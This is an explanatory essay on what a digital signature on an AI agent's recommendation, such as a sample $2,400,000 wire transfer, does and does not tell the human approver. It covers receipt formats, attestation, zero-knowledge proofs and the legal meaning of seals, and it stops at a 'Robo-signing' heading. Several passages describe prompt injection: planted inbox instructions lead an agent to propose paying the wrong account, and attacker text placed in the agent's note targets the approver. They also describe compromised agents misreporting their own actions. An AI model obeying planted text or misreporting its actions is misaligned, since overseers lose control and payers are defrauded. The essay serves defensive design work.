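# Whether a signed AI recommendation can explain a decision to a human approver

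## What a signed recommendation is and what the approver is asked to decide

A signed AI recommendation is an AI system's proposal for a specific act, such as a payment or the release of new software, digitally signed and sent to a person for approval. The act is carried out only if that person accepts the proposal. The proposals come from AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and takes each step towards a goal, using tools such as email, a database or a bank's payment interface. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives the everyday examples of a travel assistant booking a flight, a company's agent approving an invoice and a software agent deploying code.

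An agent's name covers several parts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of how computer systems identify agents, separates the trained model from the deployment around it, meaning the standing instructions, the tools the agent may use and the credentials it logs in with. An operator can change any of these without touching the model. An attacker can also in effect rewrite the instructions by planting text where the agent will read it (prompt injection). The same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so an agent's name is a rather weak guide to what the agent will do next.

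IBM describes an approval system it built with Auth0, which supplies login software, and Yubico, which supplies hardware security keys. A rule engine lets an agent's routine actions through without asking a person and holds back the risky ones. For each held action, the system sends a request to the approver, the person with authority to accept or refuse it. The approver confirms the riskiest actions by tapping a physical key. IBM's sample request, "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", includes the action, amount and payee but no reason for the payment.

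### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short code of fixed length that a program computes from a message. With the methods now in standard use, the same message always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different messages that share one. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to check whether two copies of a payment order are identical.

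A key pair is two linked numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret, often inside a device built never to release it, and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner's device uses the private key and a message to compute a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that message and that key, and the check fails if the message has changed. Someone still has to vouch for who owns the key. Unlike a handwritten signature, a digital signature is different for every message, so a forger cannot take it from one order and attach it to another.

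It matters who signs, and formats differ on this. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys formats for signed receipts, which record that an agent proposed an action, obtained approval for it or carried it out. The platform that runs the agent holds the key in one format, and the agent itself signs in another. Several put the key in a gateway that the agent's operator controls. In Figuera's own protocol, the outside service that receives the agent's request signs. An approver may also sign to record the approval, but that signature is separate from the one on the recommendation.

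### A wire transfer of $2,400,000

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for recording that a person approved an agent's action before it happened, and includes sample data. In the sample, an agent named agent-recon-7 proposes on 9 June 2026 to release a $2,400,000 wire transfer from a company's treasury system. Company policy requires two approvals for wires over $100,000. One approver is the controller, who is in charge of the company's accounts. The request is sent at 17:21:05 and expires at 17:36:05, which gives the controller 15 minutes, and the controller signs after about three and a half.

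The request comes with a note from the agent that reads "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary." The note gives the agent's reason for bringing the payment to a person, not a reason to pay. The format has room for little else, since the agent picks one of six triggers for escalation (here "magnitude"), names the company rule that applied, and may add up to 280 characters. Nothing in the sample note identifies the contract, the goods or the debt. If anything, "new beneficiary" is a reason for caution, because the kind of fraud that worries Schrock typically starts with a compromised business email account and ends with a change of payee.

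Schrock is also wary of the note because an attacker who has manipulated the agent can put any text there, aimed at the person whose job is to stop the payment. Approval software must therefore show the note as plain text, set apart from the payment details and labelled as an unverified claim. The approver is supposed to decide on the payment details, but these can be hard to read. In the sample data, the beneficiary's account appears only as a hash. For payments above a threshold that the organisation sets, the amount and the beneficiary's identifiers must also appear on a second screen that the company running the approval service does not control.

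The controller can approve, refuse or let the request lapse. A refusal is also signed, and a payment system that follows the format must reject a wire with only one of its two approvals. So the controller decides only whether this sum should go to this account now.

The payment is fictitious, and the format is one company's proposal. Schrock, who works at EMILIA Protocol, Inc., published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document filed with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's status page lists the draft as an individual submission with no publication stream, so it is not an adopted standard. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most, and the latest August 2026 version expires on 17 February 2027.

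The sample also lacks a signature on the recommendation from the agent's side. The only signatures that concern the decision are the approvers'. Schrock's format identifies the agent but never treats it as trusted. Turning the wire example into a signed recommendation requires adding the missing signature, for example from the platform that runs agent-recon-7, but nothing else has to change.

### Three questions about one recommendation

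The controller may want to know three things about the wire. The origin question is who issued the recommendation and whether anyone has altered it since. The causal question is what in the inputs and the model produced the recommendation. The justification question is whether there are good reasons to do what it proposes, in this case to send the money. People often confuse these questions, partly because "why is it recommending this?" can mean either of the last two. But any one of them can be fully answered while the others remain unanswered.

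If the platform's signature is valid, the controller knows that the proposal came from the holder of the platform's key and that nobody changed the amount on the way. But the signature would be equally valid if the agent had based its proposal on a forged invoice in its inbox. Gabbay makes the general point that signatures authenticate origin but cannot prove in advance that an action will meet correctness or safety conditions. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that provenance records can prove where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why it acts as it does.

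Suppose the recommendation is unsigned, but engineers have a full record of the agent's run. They find that the agent proposed paying a new account because of one email, in which a supplier announced new bank details, and that without this email it would have proposed paying the old account. Whether anyone can establish this much about a language model is a hard question, but if they could, the finding would explain what caused the proposal. It would not establish whether the email is genuine or whether the company owes the money, though it would give the controller a good idea of what to check. It also would not establish that the request on the controller's screen came from the agent unchanged, because without a signature somebody could have swapped the account number after the agent finished.

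Or the controller ignores the agent altogether, rings the supplier on a number already on file, confirms the new account, and finds a contract and a delivery record for $2,400,000. There are good reasons to pay. They would be just as good if an impostor had sent the proposal, or if the agent had arrived at it by misreading an unrelated invoice. (The security staff would want to hear about both.)

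*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a proposal for how agents should keep track of what they have stored as true, makes some of the same distinctions. It separates the authentication of a source from evidential support, and both from truth. Under this scheme, proof that a named party wrote a statement does not establish that the party was honest or accurate. The scheme has six such dimensions, and none concerns what happened inside the model, which may be why the causal question is so easily overlooked in this literature.

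To establish more than origin, Gabbay proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic proof that its action satisfies a formal rule. The recipient could check the proof without trusting the agent. For the wire, the rule might be that the amount is within the account's balance and the payee is on an approved list. Such a proof would answer only the part of the justification question that someone has written down as a rule. Gabbay notes that it cannot show that the rule was the right one. A payment can comply with a company's wire policy even if the debt it is meant to settle does not exist.

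An answer can also exist without the approver understanding it. The contract behind the wire might make payment due only after an inspection, and the controller might have that clause on the screen but read past it. The signature would be the same either way. Vendors sometimes overstate what a signature proves. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, an opinion piece by a Yubico product manager, promises "cryptographic proof of human intent" from the touch of a hardware key. Schrock claims only that a signature made in much the same way shows that a user was present and performed an act of approval towards the signed data. It does not establish comprehension, even where further evidence ties the text prepared for display to the exact payment. Schrock's claim is more reliable, because a person can touch a key without having read anything.

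### Three views of what an approver needs

People who build approval systems often hold that verifiable records deserve more trust than explanations do. Hintz, writing for Proof, a company that sells such records, uses the heading "Trust in AI comes from evidence, not explanations" in *Agentic AI Needs Verifiable Records to Be Trusted* (2026). On this view, the operator of a system can edit its logs, and a model's output shows what the model generated, not what anyone authorised. A useful record is one that an outsider can check without trusting the platform it came from. Figuera adds that when an agent is compromised, the code that misbehaved also writes the account of what happened, so the agent can't be relied on to report its own actions. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) says that explanations given for approval "may be persuasive but are often unverifiable", and that the decision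 should rest instead on a structured record of the proposed change, the state of the system, the policies applied, the assessed risk and the limits on execution.

The distrust seems well founded, but the questions Hintz wants the record to settle are ones an auditor asks afterwards: who authorised the action, what exactly happened, and whether anyone has altered the evidence. At 17:22 the controller has to decide whether to pay, and even a flawless record of the proposal does not supply the missing reason to do so. The structured record comes closer to supplying one, to the extent that its policies capture what makes a payment right.

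The opposing view is that approval is a formality unless the approver understands the reasons for the decision. On this view, a controller who cannot say why the money should be sent is only signing off on a decision that the agent has already made. *Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that in fields such as medicine, where the final decision can affect people deeply, trust in the machine cannot be blind and it is extremely important to understand why a decision was taken. Participants in a study of bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), held that AI advisers should justify their decisions to the same extent as human judges. That is evidence of what people expect, but it leaves open whether judges decide any better once they have the justification. Schrock, who belongs to the record-keeping camp, also gives this view some practical support.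 He calls rubber-stamping "the empirical failure mode of every human-in-the-loop control under volume" and warns that a checkpoint which never refuses anything may be purely ceremonial.

Much depends on which reasons the approver has to understand. If the controller has the contract and the supplier's confirmation, the approval does not seem hollow merely because the agent's inner workings are unclear. There is a stronger case for requiring the agent's own reasons when the approver cannot check the case independently and has to rely on the agent's judgement.

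The last view is that recommendations from a source with a proven record need no explanation. If several hundred earlier proposals from agent-recon-7 had all been sound, the controller would have grounds to accept the next one without knowing how the agent reached it, much as people rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. On this view, the causal question hardly matters, and the controller relies on past success instead of an answer to the justification question. The origin question matters more, because the record helps only if this recommendation comes from the source that earned it. A record built on familiar suppliers may not extend to a new beneficiary.

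## What a cryptographic signature on a recommendation certifies

Agent-recon-7's past successes help the controller judge this proposal only if agent-recon-7 really sent it, and a digital signature is the usual way to check. *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes only two assurances: who signed the message and whether anyone has changed it since. Engineers can attach stronger proofs about the software, the hardware or the computation. These give the controller more information, but less about the agent's reasons than one might expect.

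### Key generation, signing and verification

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the digital signature in 1976. For some years afterwards people called signature schemes secure without specifying against what kind of attack, and several schemes turned out to be forgeable. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set out definitions that cryptographers still use. A scheme in their sense contains three algorithms:

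1. Key generation takes a security parameter *k*, which governs the length of the keys, and produces a matching public key *P* and private key *S*. It has to use random numbers, since otherwise an adversary could predict the private key.
2. Signing takes a message *M* and the private key and produces a signature *s*. It may use random numbers too, in which case one message can have many valid signatures.
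3. Verification takes *s*, *M* and *P* and returns true or false.

A definition of security has to fix what the attacker may do beforehand and what counts as success, and this one is strict on both. The attacker may ask the real signer to sign any messages at all, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones (an adaptive chosen-message attack). The attacker then succeeds by producing a valid signature on even one message that the signer never signed, including a meaningless one (an existential forgery). Suppose the attacker has collected signatures on messages $M_1, \dots, M_q$ and outputs a message $M^*$ with a signature $s^*$. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every attacker whose running time is at most polynomial in $k$, the probability

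$$\Pr\left[V(s^*, M^*, P) = \text{true} \ \text{ and } \ M^* \notin \{M_1, \dots, M_q\}\right]$$

shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $k$ grows. The promise is conditional. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for their own scheme on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

In the plainest form of RSA, an early signature scheme, messages are numbers, and multiplying the signatures of two messages gives the signature of their product. An attacker who wants a signature on 15 can ask for signatures on 3 and 5, which look harmless, and multiply them to get a forgery without learning the private key. Modern versions hash and pad the message before signing it, which breaks this relation. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves RSA in this form, along with methods that use elliptic curves.

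Goldwasser and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker can choose the messages to be signed with the example of a notary public, who has to sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. A platform that signs whatever its agent outputs is in much the same position, since anyone who can email the agent has some influence over the output.

The definition also doesn't count getting the real signer to sign something as forgery, which matters a great deal for agents. If someone plants an instruction in agent-recon-7's inbox and the agent responds by proposing a payment to the wrong account, the platform's signature on that proposal is genuine and the signature scheme has worked as designed.

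### One message, several possible histories

Verification takes the message, the signature and the signer's public key as inputs, so its result does not depend on how the message was produced. Suppose the message is an order to pay $2,400,000 to a given account. The agent may have checked an invoice against a contract or misread one, or a developer may have left the order there as test data. In each case, the platform's signing software receives the same bytes. Some approved signature schemes use no random numbers when signing, so they produce identical signatures in all three cases. With schemes that do use random numbers, the signatures differ, but they would differ just as much if the same process ran twice, and all of them verify.

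The message and its signature don't contain enough information to reconstruct the process that produced the recommendation. A longer key or a better algorithm would not change this.

To give the controller facts about the process, the platform could sign a record that includes the model's version, a hash of every document the agent read and the reasons the agent wrote down. Nobody could then alter these entries unnoticed, and the platform could hardly deny having issued them, which is valuable in a dispute. But the signature on a record that reads "version 4.2 produced this proposal from invoice 118" verifies whether or not that is what happened. How much the controller can conclude from the record depends on whether the signer is honest and was in a position to know.

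### Signing the wire

Schrock's receipt format details what goes into a signed message. Its steps lead to the approver's signature, but a platform could sign a recommendation in much the same way.

The software starts with a record of the payment in JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. The record for the wire includes the amount, the currency, the hash of the payee's account and a few other details. Programs may write the same record differently, for example by putting the currency before the amount or adding spaces. These differences don't matter to a reader, but they would change the hash completely. So the software rewrites the record in one fixed form, with sorted fields and no optional spaces. This is called canonical serialisation. The software must also reject a record in which a field appears twice, because one program might read the first amount and another the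 second.

The software then applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to produce a 256-bit digest called the action hash, which represents the payment from then on. The record contains only a hash of the payee's account number, but the system that will make the payment can still check the number by hashing the real one and comparing the two hashes.

If the controller signed only the action hash, the signature would also be valid for any later request with the same record. The software therefore builds another record for each approver, called the authorization context, which combines the action hash with the conditions of this approval. It includes a hash of the exact policy, the approver's identifier, the address of the payment service meant to rely on the approval, the times of issue and expiry, and a nonce. The nonce is a random number of at least 128 bits, used only once so that nobody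 can present an old approval as a new one. If policy requires two approvers, both contexts also include the same random request identifier, so that nobody can combine the controller's approval from one request with a colleague's approval from another.

The software serialises and hashes the context in the same way as the payment record. The controller's security key checks a fingerprint or a PIN and signs the resulting hash, at 17:24:40 in the sample. Before paying, the payment system recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures against the company's directory of approvers' keys, compares the signed policy with the current one and confirms that the time limit has not passed. The outcome is "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". It is "indeterminate" if, for example, the system cannot reach the current policy.

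By the end of these steps, the controller's signature is valid only for one payment, one policy version, one payment service and a 15-minute window, which gives strong protection against tampering and reuse. But ordinary software could fill in every required field without access to the model. Even a program that picked payees at random could produce a recommendation that passes every step.

### Who holds the key

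Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* treats the identity of a key's owner and the owner's possession of the private key as separate matters to establish. A valid signature supports different conclusions depending on who owns the key.

Suppose the key belongs to the agent. A language model only produces text, so in practice the key sits in the program around the model or in a device attached to it. The signature shows that something with access to that key issued the proposal. The makers of Pipelock, a product in Figuera's survey of receipt formats, regard signing inside the agent's own process as the weakest arrangement, since whatever takes over the process can also sign. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes to move the keys into a separate program backed by secure hardware. The agent could then ask for a signature but never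 touch a key, and an attacker who controls the text that the agent reads could at most cause it to request actions. This would protect the key well. It would not stop the agent from requesting the wrong payment and getting a valid signature on it, provided the payment is of a kind the agent may request. (Nobody has fully built the design yet.)

If a gateway holds the key, the signature shows that the request passed through the gateway in this form and, where the gateway applies rules, that the gateway let it through. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company NordenSoft, describes an approval record that names the approver in a field and that the gateway signs with its own key. The signature establishes that the gateway issued the record and that the record has not changed since, but not who physically approved or whether the named person held a key. A record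 that reads "approved by the controller" can therefore carry a valid signature even if the controller signed nothing. Schrock allows for a similar arrangement in older systems, where the company that runs the approval service signs on the approver's behalf, and advises anyone relying on such a receipt to treat it as a statement by that company.

The model provider, the company that runs the language model on its servers, could also sign each reply to show that its service returned the text. The provider is better placed than anyone else to study the causal question because it has the model's internals, but the signature carries no information about them. The provider also sees only the text that the agent's software sends it, so it cannot tell whether the invoice in that text is genuine. Its signature does not cover how the software later turns the reply into a payment order.

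When the approver holds the key, the signature is evidence of approval but doesn't show where the recommendation came from. Only a directory links the key to a person. In Schrock's sample, the directory matches the identifier "jchen-controller" to a Jordan Chen, and whoever controls the directory could enter a different key under Chen's name. Schrock therefore wants the approver's organisation to sign the directory, or at least countersign each new entry, so that the company running the approval service cannot make entries alone.

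Figuera prefers the signer to be the outside service that receives the agent's request, which has the advantage of independence from the agent and its operator. The service's receipt records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. But for the wire transfer, the bank's receipt would arrive after the agent had sent the bank its request, too late for a controller who is still deciding whether to approve it.

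All of this assumes that nobody else can use the key, and NIST warns that following its standard does not make a particular implementation secure. In Toraman's example, the draft's reference software keeps the signing key for its execution grants (one-time permissions to act) as a string in the memory of the process that the grants are meant to protect. Until that changes, the draft does not claim that the resulting authority is unforgeable.

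### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt that passes every check in Schrock's format shows that enrolled keys signed this exact payment, under this policy and within the time allowed. According to the draft, checking a receipt offline does not establish whether the approver's key is still in good standing, whether another system has already accepted the same approval, whether the approver understood the payment, whether the payment is legal or safe, or whether anyone carried it out.

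Some of the gaps in what a receipt certifies have technical remedies. If the company revokes the controller's key at 18:00, a receipt from 17:24 still verifies because it is evidence only about that time, but anyone can check the online directory to see whether the key is still valid. Two payment systems that share no records could each act on the same approval, and a shared record of used approvals prevents this. But the procedure does not check whether the approver understood the payment or whether the payment is legal or safe, so a wire to a company under sanctions could still produce a valid receipt.

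Schrock has also verified a simplified model of the protocol by machine. The results confirm, among other things, that an agent cannot approve its own request and that nobody can use an approval twice within one system. The draft notes that they prove nothing about any AI model's behaviour.

Toraman identifies two more gaps that matter to an approver. A correctly signed decision under a corrupt policy is cryptographically valid but still wrong; in the draft's words, "Signatures authenticate authorship, never wisdom." People may also approve each action in a series whose combined effect no approver would have sanctioned. For example, ten wires of $240,000 to the same new beneficiary might each look routine. Both drafts come from companies with a product to promote, and these admissions are more credible because they run against the companies' interests.

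### What the approver saw

A security key signs a hash, which a person can't interpret. The controller reads a screen, so somebody has to make sure the screen and the hash are for the same payment. This requirement is called "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen coined the term in 1998.

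Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the slogan is wrong as it stands. What a person signs is a string of bits, and nobody ever sees the bits, only one of their possible presentations. They propose a definition that compares presentations instead. Let *doc* be the string of bits, $F_S$ the chain of steps that turns it into something readable on the signer's side, and $F_V$ the same for anyone who verifies the signature later. The requirement is

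$$F_S(doc) \equiv F_V(doc)$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two presentations have the same meaning, and it has to hold at any later time and on any machine. The two need not look the same. An order that arrives by fax in poor quality is still the same order if it is complete and unambiguous. In the wire example, "$2,400,000.00" on the controller's phone and "USD 2400000.00" on an auditor's computer would satisfy the definition. A screen that left out the currency would not.

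On ordinary equipment, it is hard to guarantee that what signers see is what they sign. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) consider it extremely difficult to assess the integrity of a general-purpose computer, and conclude that signing on one is in principle untrustworthy. Their method applies directly only to plain-text documents.

Schrock requires the approval software to draw the screen from the exact record that it hashes, never from a separate description. A receipt alone cannot prove that the software did this, so the format includes an optional display hash. In one version, the software generates the screen text from the payment record by a fixed rule, hashes that text, and places the hash in the authorization context before the controller signs. An auditor can later apply the same rule to the payment record and compare the hashes. The check fails if the hashes differ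 or if the evidence comes from a source the auditor has no reason to trust.

A successful check ties the prepared text to the payment. Like touching a key, it doesn't show whether the controller understood the text. According to Schrock, it also doesn't prove that the text appeared on the screen as claimed or that the controller legally consented. Toraman similarly says that a device that signs a request without opening it leaves the same evidence as one that opened, read and approved it.

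Even if the display worked perfectly and the controller understood every word, the controller would know the amount, the payee, the policy and the deadline, but not why the agent proposed the payment. Display binding guarantees that the record is shown accurately, but the record does not include what caused the proposal.

### Where the software came from

Signatures can certify facts about the process as well as the message. The most widely available method is build provenance, a signed record of how a piece of software was built. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies this to the agent card, a document that describes an AI agent to other agents. The automated build system proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes. The build system signs the card together with the name of the source repository, the exact version of the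 source and the workflow that produced the card. A public log that allows additions but no deletions records the signing, and the build system then deletes the private key so that nobody can steal it later.

This shows that the card came from a known source through a known procedure, which a signature on the payment does not show. If a company extended the practice to all of agent-recon-7's software, the controller could be confident that the agent is the version the security staff reviewed. It would also support the argument from past performance, since several hundred sound proposals from one version are little evidence of how a different version will perform.

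Provenance can't explain why an agent recommended a particular payment, because it describes a build that was complete before the invoice arrived. The same build will propose paying different accounts depending on what it finds in the inbox, and the provenance record is identical in each case. Red Hat also notes that neither provenance nor a check on the running agent's identity proves that the agent has the skills its card claims. The scheme is still in development, and for now the system accepts agent cards with no provenance, even where it blocks cards whose provenance fails the check.

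### Which software is running

Hardware attestation identifies a program at the time it is used. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier compares this hash with the expected one to check which program is running.

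Ganesan sorts attestations into four levels by how much they cover. At level 0, the keys are in ordinary software. At level 1, they are in the platform's own key store, without hardware isolation. At level 2, dedicated hardware protects the keys, but the rest of the machine is open to interference. A developer's laptop typically reaches this level. Only level 3 also puts the agent's code inside the protected area. An attestation from a laptop is therefore good evidence of where the key is but poor evidence of what the agent was running when it made its proposal.

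At level 3, the controller could know that the approved code, and potentially the exact model, was in place at 17:21. But the measurement is the same for every input, so it cannot show whether a proposal rests on a contract or on a misreading. It also does not protect against planted instructions, because an email that tells the agent to use a new account is data, which the approved code processes as designed.

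Attestation can still help engineers investigate the causal question. If the attested software also signs hashes of everything the model received and returned, engineers can later confirm that they have the right model and inputs. An explanation based on the wrong model version or an edited prompt would be worthless. Engineers still have to run experiments on the model to answer the causal question.

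### Proof that a model computed this output

Attestation requires trust in the chip's maker, but a zero-knowledge proof can work without it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes such a proof as a protocol in which a prover shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The paper's working example proves only that an agent's request satisfies an access policy, and the calculation does not involve the agent's language model.

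A proof of inference would cover the model's own computation. Suppose the provider publishes a hash $h$ of the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and keeps the weights themselves secret. Write $f_w(x)$ for the output that a model with weights $w$ gives on input $x$. The provider then proves, for a stated input $x$ and output $y$, that it knows weights $w$ such that

$$H(w) = h \quad \text{and} \quad f_w(x) = y.$$

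Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so $x$ has to include the random numbers. To construct the proof, the provider's software must express the model's calculations as equations and show that they all hold. This generally takes far more computation than running the model, and the amount grows with the model's size. That is a serious obstacle for large language models, which perform billions of multiplications for each word.

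The proof also shows that this output came from this model on this input. A provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model could not produce the proof, and neither could an operator who edited the reply.

The proof explains the output in a weak sense: the model proposed the new account because that is what $f_w$ gives on $x$. The same kind of explanation applies to every output the model has produced. The controller wants to know which part of $x$ led to the proposal. $x$ includes the supplier's email, the standing instructions and the list of past payments, and the value of $f_w$ at a single input doesn't show which of them mattered. The technique also hides the weights by design, so the verifier learns nothing about the model's internal workings except that they produced $y$.

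A pair of proofs could explain more than one. The second would use $x'$, the input without the email, keep the random numbers the same, and show that $f_w(x')$ is a proposal to pay the old account. Together the proofs would show that the email made the difference in this comparison, and the controller would not have to trust the provider about it. But the explanation comes from the comparison, and somebody would have to suspect the email before choosing $x'$. Engineers who trust their own copy of the model could make the same comparison without any cryptography.

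### Proof that an explanation program ran correctly

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover programs that explain a model's outputs. One such program, $E$, runs a model $f_w$ on many slightly altered versions of an input $x$ and scores how much each part of $x$ mattered. A provider could prove that the scores $e$ satisfy $e = E(f_w, x)$ for the model whose hash it has published. This would be useful where the model is secret and its owner has a motive to look good. Without such a proof, a lender that refuses a loan could give the applicant any scores it liked, and the applicant could not check them.

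Such a proof comes closer to the causal question than the others because it certifies something meant as an answer, but the quality of that answer depends entirely on $E$. Suppose agent-recon-7 proposes a new account only when an email announces new bank details and the sender's name matches a known supplier. A program that scores each part of the input separately can show that both mattered, but not that neither has any effect without the other, which is what the controller would most need to know before deciding whether to ring the supplier. The proof would correctly certify these scores as the output of $E$, but it would not establish that $E$ gives a faithful account of the model. Establishing that requires testing $E$ against what the model actually does.

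## What an institution's signature adds

Many institutions check what they sign, so an approver may well trust a signature from a company or a public body more than one from an agent's software. But an institution can also sign a document only to show that it issued it, and that signature verifies in the same way. If the company that operates agent-recon-7's platform signs the proposal to send $2,400,000, the controller still has to find out whether anyone there checked the payment before signing, and how often such checks catch a bad payment.

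### Seals and personal signatures

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, only a natural person (a human being) can create an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company, creates an electronic seal instead. Both can use the same cryptography, but their legal effects differ. "Qualified" versions have the strongest effects and require a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. A qualified signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one. For a qualified seal, a court starts from the assumption that the data came from the named organisation and that nobody has changed it.

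The presumption does not extend to the content. *Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic seals* (2016), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the example of an invoice, where a company's seal does not make the figures correct or fair.

The rules on controlling the key are also looser for seals. An advanced signature, the level below a qualified one, requires a key that the signatory can keep under "sole control". For a seal, the organisation only has to control the key, and several employees may be able to use it. In an example from ENISA, a hospital validly seals hundreds of documents a day with a key that stays active on a server for several hours, so that nobody has to enter the director's PIN each time.

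An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it can't create a signature or a seal as the regulation defines them. A company would have to seal the agent's recommendations, and it could do so automatically, like the hospital. The controller would then have strong legal evidence of which company issued the proposal, but couldn't tell from the seal whether anyone there had read it.

Knowing who issued a recommendation has practical value. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law has to connect each AI action to a human before it can hold the right person liable. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. Each of the company's actions would have to carry a digital certificate, and the owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If companies were similarly liable for the recommendations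 they sign, they would have a motive to check them first, though some might still decide that paying for occasional mistakes is cheaper.

An institution can also sign a mandate before the agent proposes anything. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a mandate that lists the tools an agent may use and the limits on each, such as a maximum payment. It also specifies which actions can go ahead automatically and which need a person's confirmation. A program between the agent and its tools enforces the mandate. When the program holds an action back, the approver sees the action next to the clause that triggered the hold.

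With a mandate, the company vouches for a class of actions without judging any particular one. Racioppi describes the mandate's limits as a matter of "authority, not competence", since an action within them can still be a bad idea. The system is still being built, and the paper offers a plan for testing it but no results.

### Review, approval, responsibility or authorship

Some rules require signers to state what they mean by signing. In the United States, a Food and Drug Administration rule that covers many of drug manufacturers' electronic records, 21 CFR 11.50, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature. The government's online text, eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, gives "review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" as examples. The meaning must appear wherever people read the record, on screen or on paper.

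The rule does not cover wire transfers, but the same labels would work for them. The platform could sign the proposal as author, a clerk who had compared the invoice with the contract could sign as reviewer, and the controller could sign as approver. These labels would keep people from mistaking the platform's signature for a second opinion.

Engineers have built a similar distinction into signature formats. *CMS Advanced Electronic Signatures* (Pinkas, 2008) defines an optional field, protected by the signature, in which signers state what they commit to. "Proof of approval" means that the signer approved the content. "Proof of creation" means that the signer created the message but did not necessarily approve or send it. "Proof of origin" is broader than either, because the signer acknowledges having created, approved and sent the message. A company signing its agent's proposals without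 endorsing them could honestly choose "proof of creation". It could also omit the field, and the controller would then have to guess what the signature meant.

Specialists have disagreed about what a signature alone implies. In 2001 a participant on an IETF mailing list asked for a way to sign a message while disapproving of it. The reply, in *Re: draft-ietf-smime-esformats Commitment Indication Type Attribute* (2001), was that people who do not approve should not sign. Schrock's receipt format, by contrast, has approvers sign their refusals too. Software that checked the controller's signature but not the decision it covered could therefore mistake a refusal for an approval.

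A label also doesn't show how much work the signer did. In *Signatures*, a question-and-answer column in BioPharm International, a reader reports that an auditor objected to documents with up to 10 reviewers because nothing defined what each was supposed to review. The columnist replies that the regulations give little detail on this. With ten signatures on a page, each reviewer may assume that someone else checked the figures. A controller who sees "reviewed" on a wire proposal would do well to ask what the reviewer checked and against what.

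### How much evidence a signature provides

Suppose that 5% of an agent's recommendations are bad, meaning an approver with all the facts would refuse them. If an institution signs every recommendation, 5% of the signed ones are bad, so the signature is no evidence of quality.

Suppose the institution signs only recommendations that pass a check, and the check passes 99% of good recommendations and 40% of bad ones. If 9,500 out of 10,000 recommendations are good and 500 are bad, the institution signs 9,405 good ones and 200 bad ones, so about 2.1% of the signed recommendations are bad.

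The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{signed})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{signed})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{signed} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{signed} \mid \text{bad})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a good recommendation is to be signed than a bad one. In the example it is 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5, and it raises the odds that a signed recommendation is good from 19 to 1 to about 47 to 1. If an institution signs everything, the ratio is 1 and the signature doesn't change the odds.

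The table applies the rule to several ways of signing, always starting from 5% bad recommendations.

| How the institution signs | Good ones signed | Bad ones signed | Likelihood ratio | Bad ones among the signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 1 | 5% |
| Signs what passes the check | 99% | 40% | 2.5 | 2.1% |
| Requires two independent checks of this kind | 98% | 16% | 6.1 | 0.9% |
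| Uses the single check, but every bad proposal is a fraud designed to pass it | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 4.6% |

Rejecting many proposals helps only if the rejections fall mainly on bad ones. The row with two checks applies to the wire because company policy requires two approvals. The second approval brings the share of bad payments below 1% only if the second approver would catch errors that the first missed. If the second approver signs because the first did, the share stays at 2.1%. The last row shows that figures from ordinary use can mislead. A check that catches most honest mistakes may catch few forged invoices, since the forger tries to make them pass that check.

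A missing signature can be much stronger evidence than a signature. In the example with one check, the institution refuses to sign 395 recommendations, of which 300 are bad, so an unsigned recommendation is bad about 76% of the time. If an institution signs everything, the approver also loses this warning.

The controller can't work out either pass rate from the signature. The institution could estimate them, for example by adding known bad proposals to the queue and counting how many it signs. Without such an estimate, "signed by the finance department" is evidence of quality only to the extent that the controller already knows how the department works.

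### Robo-signing

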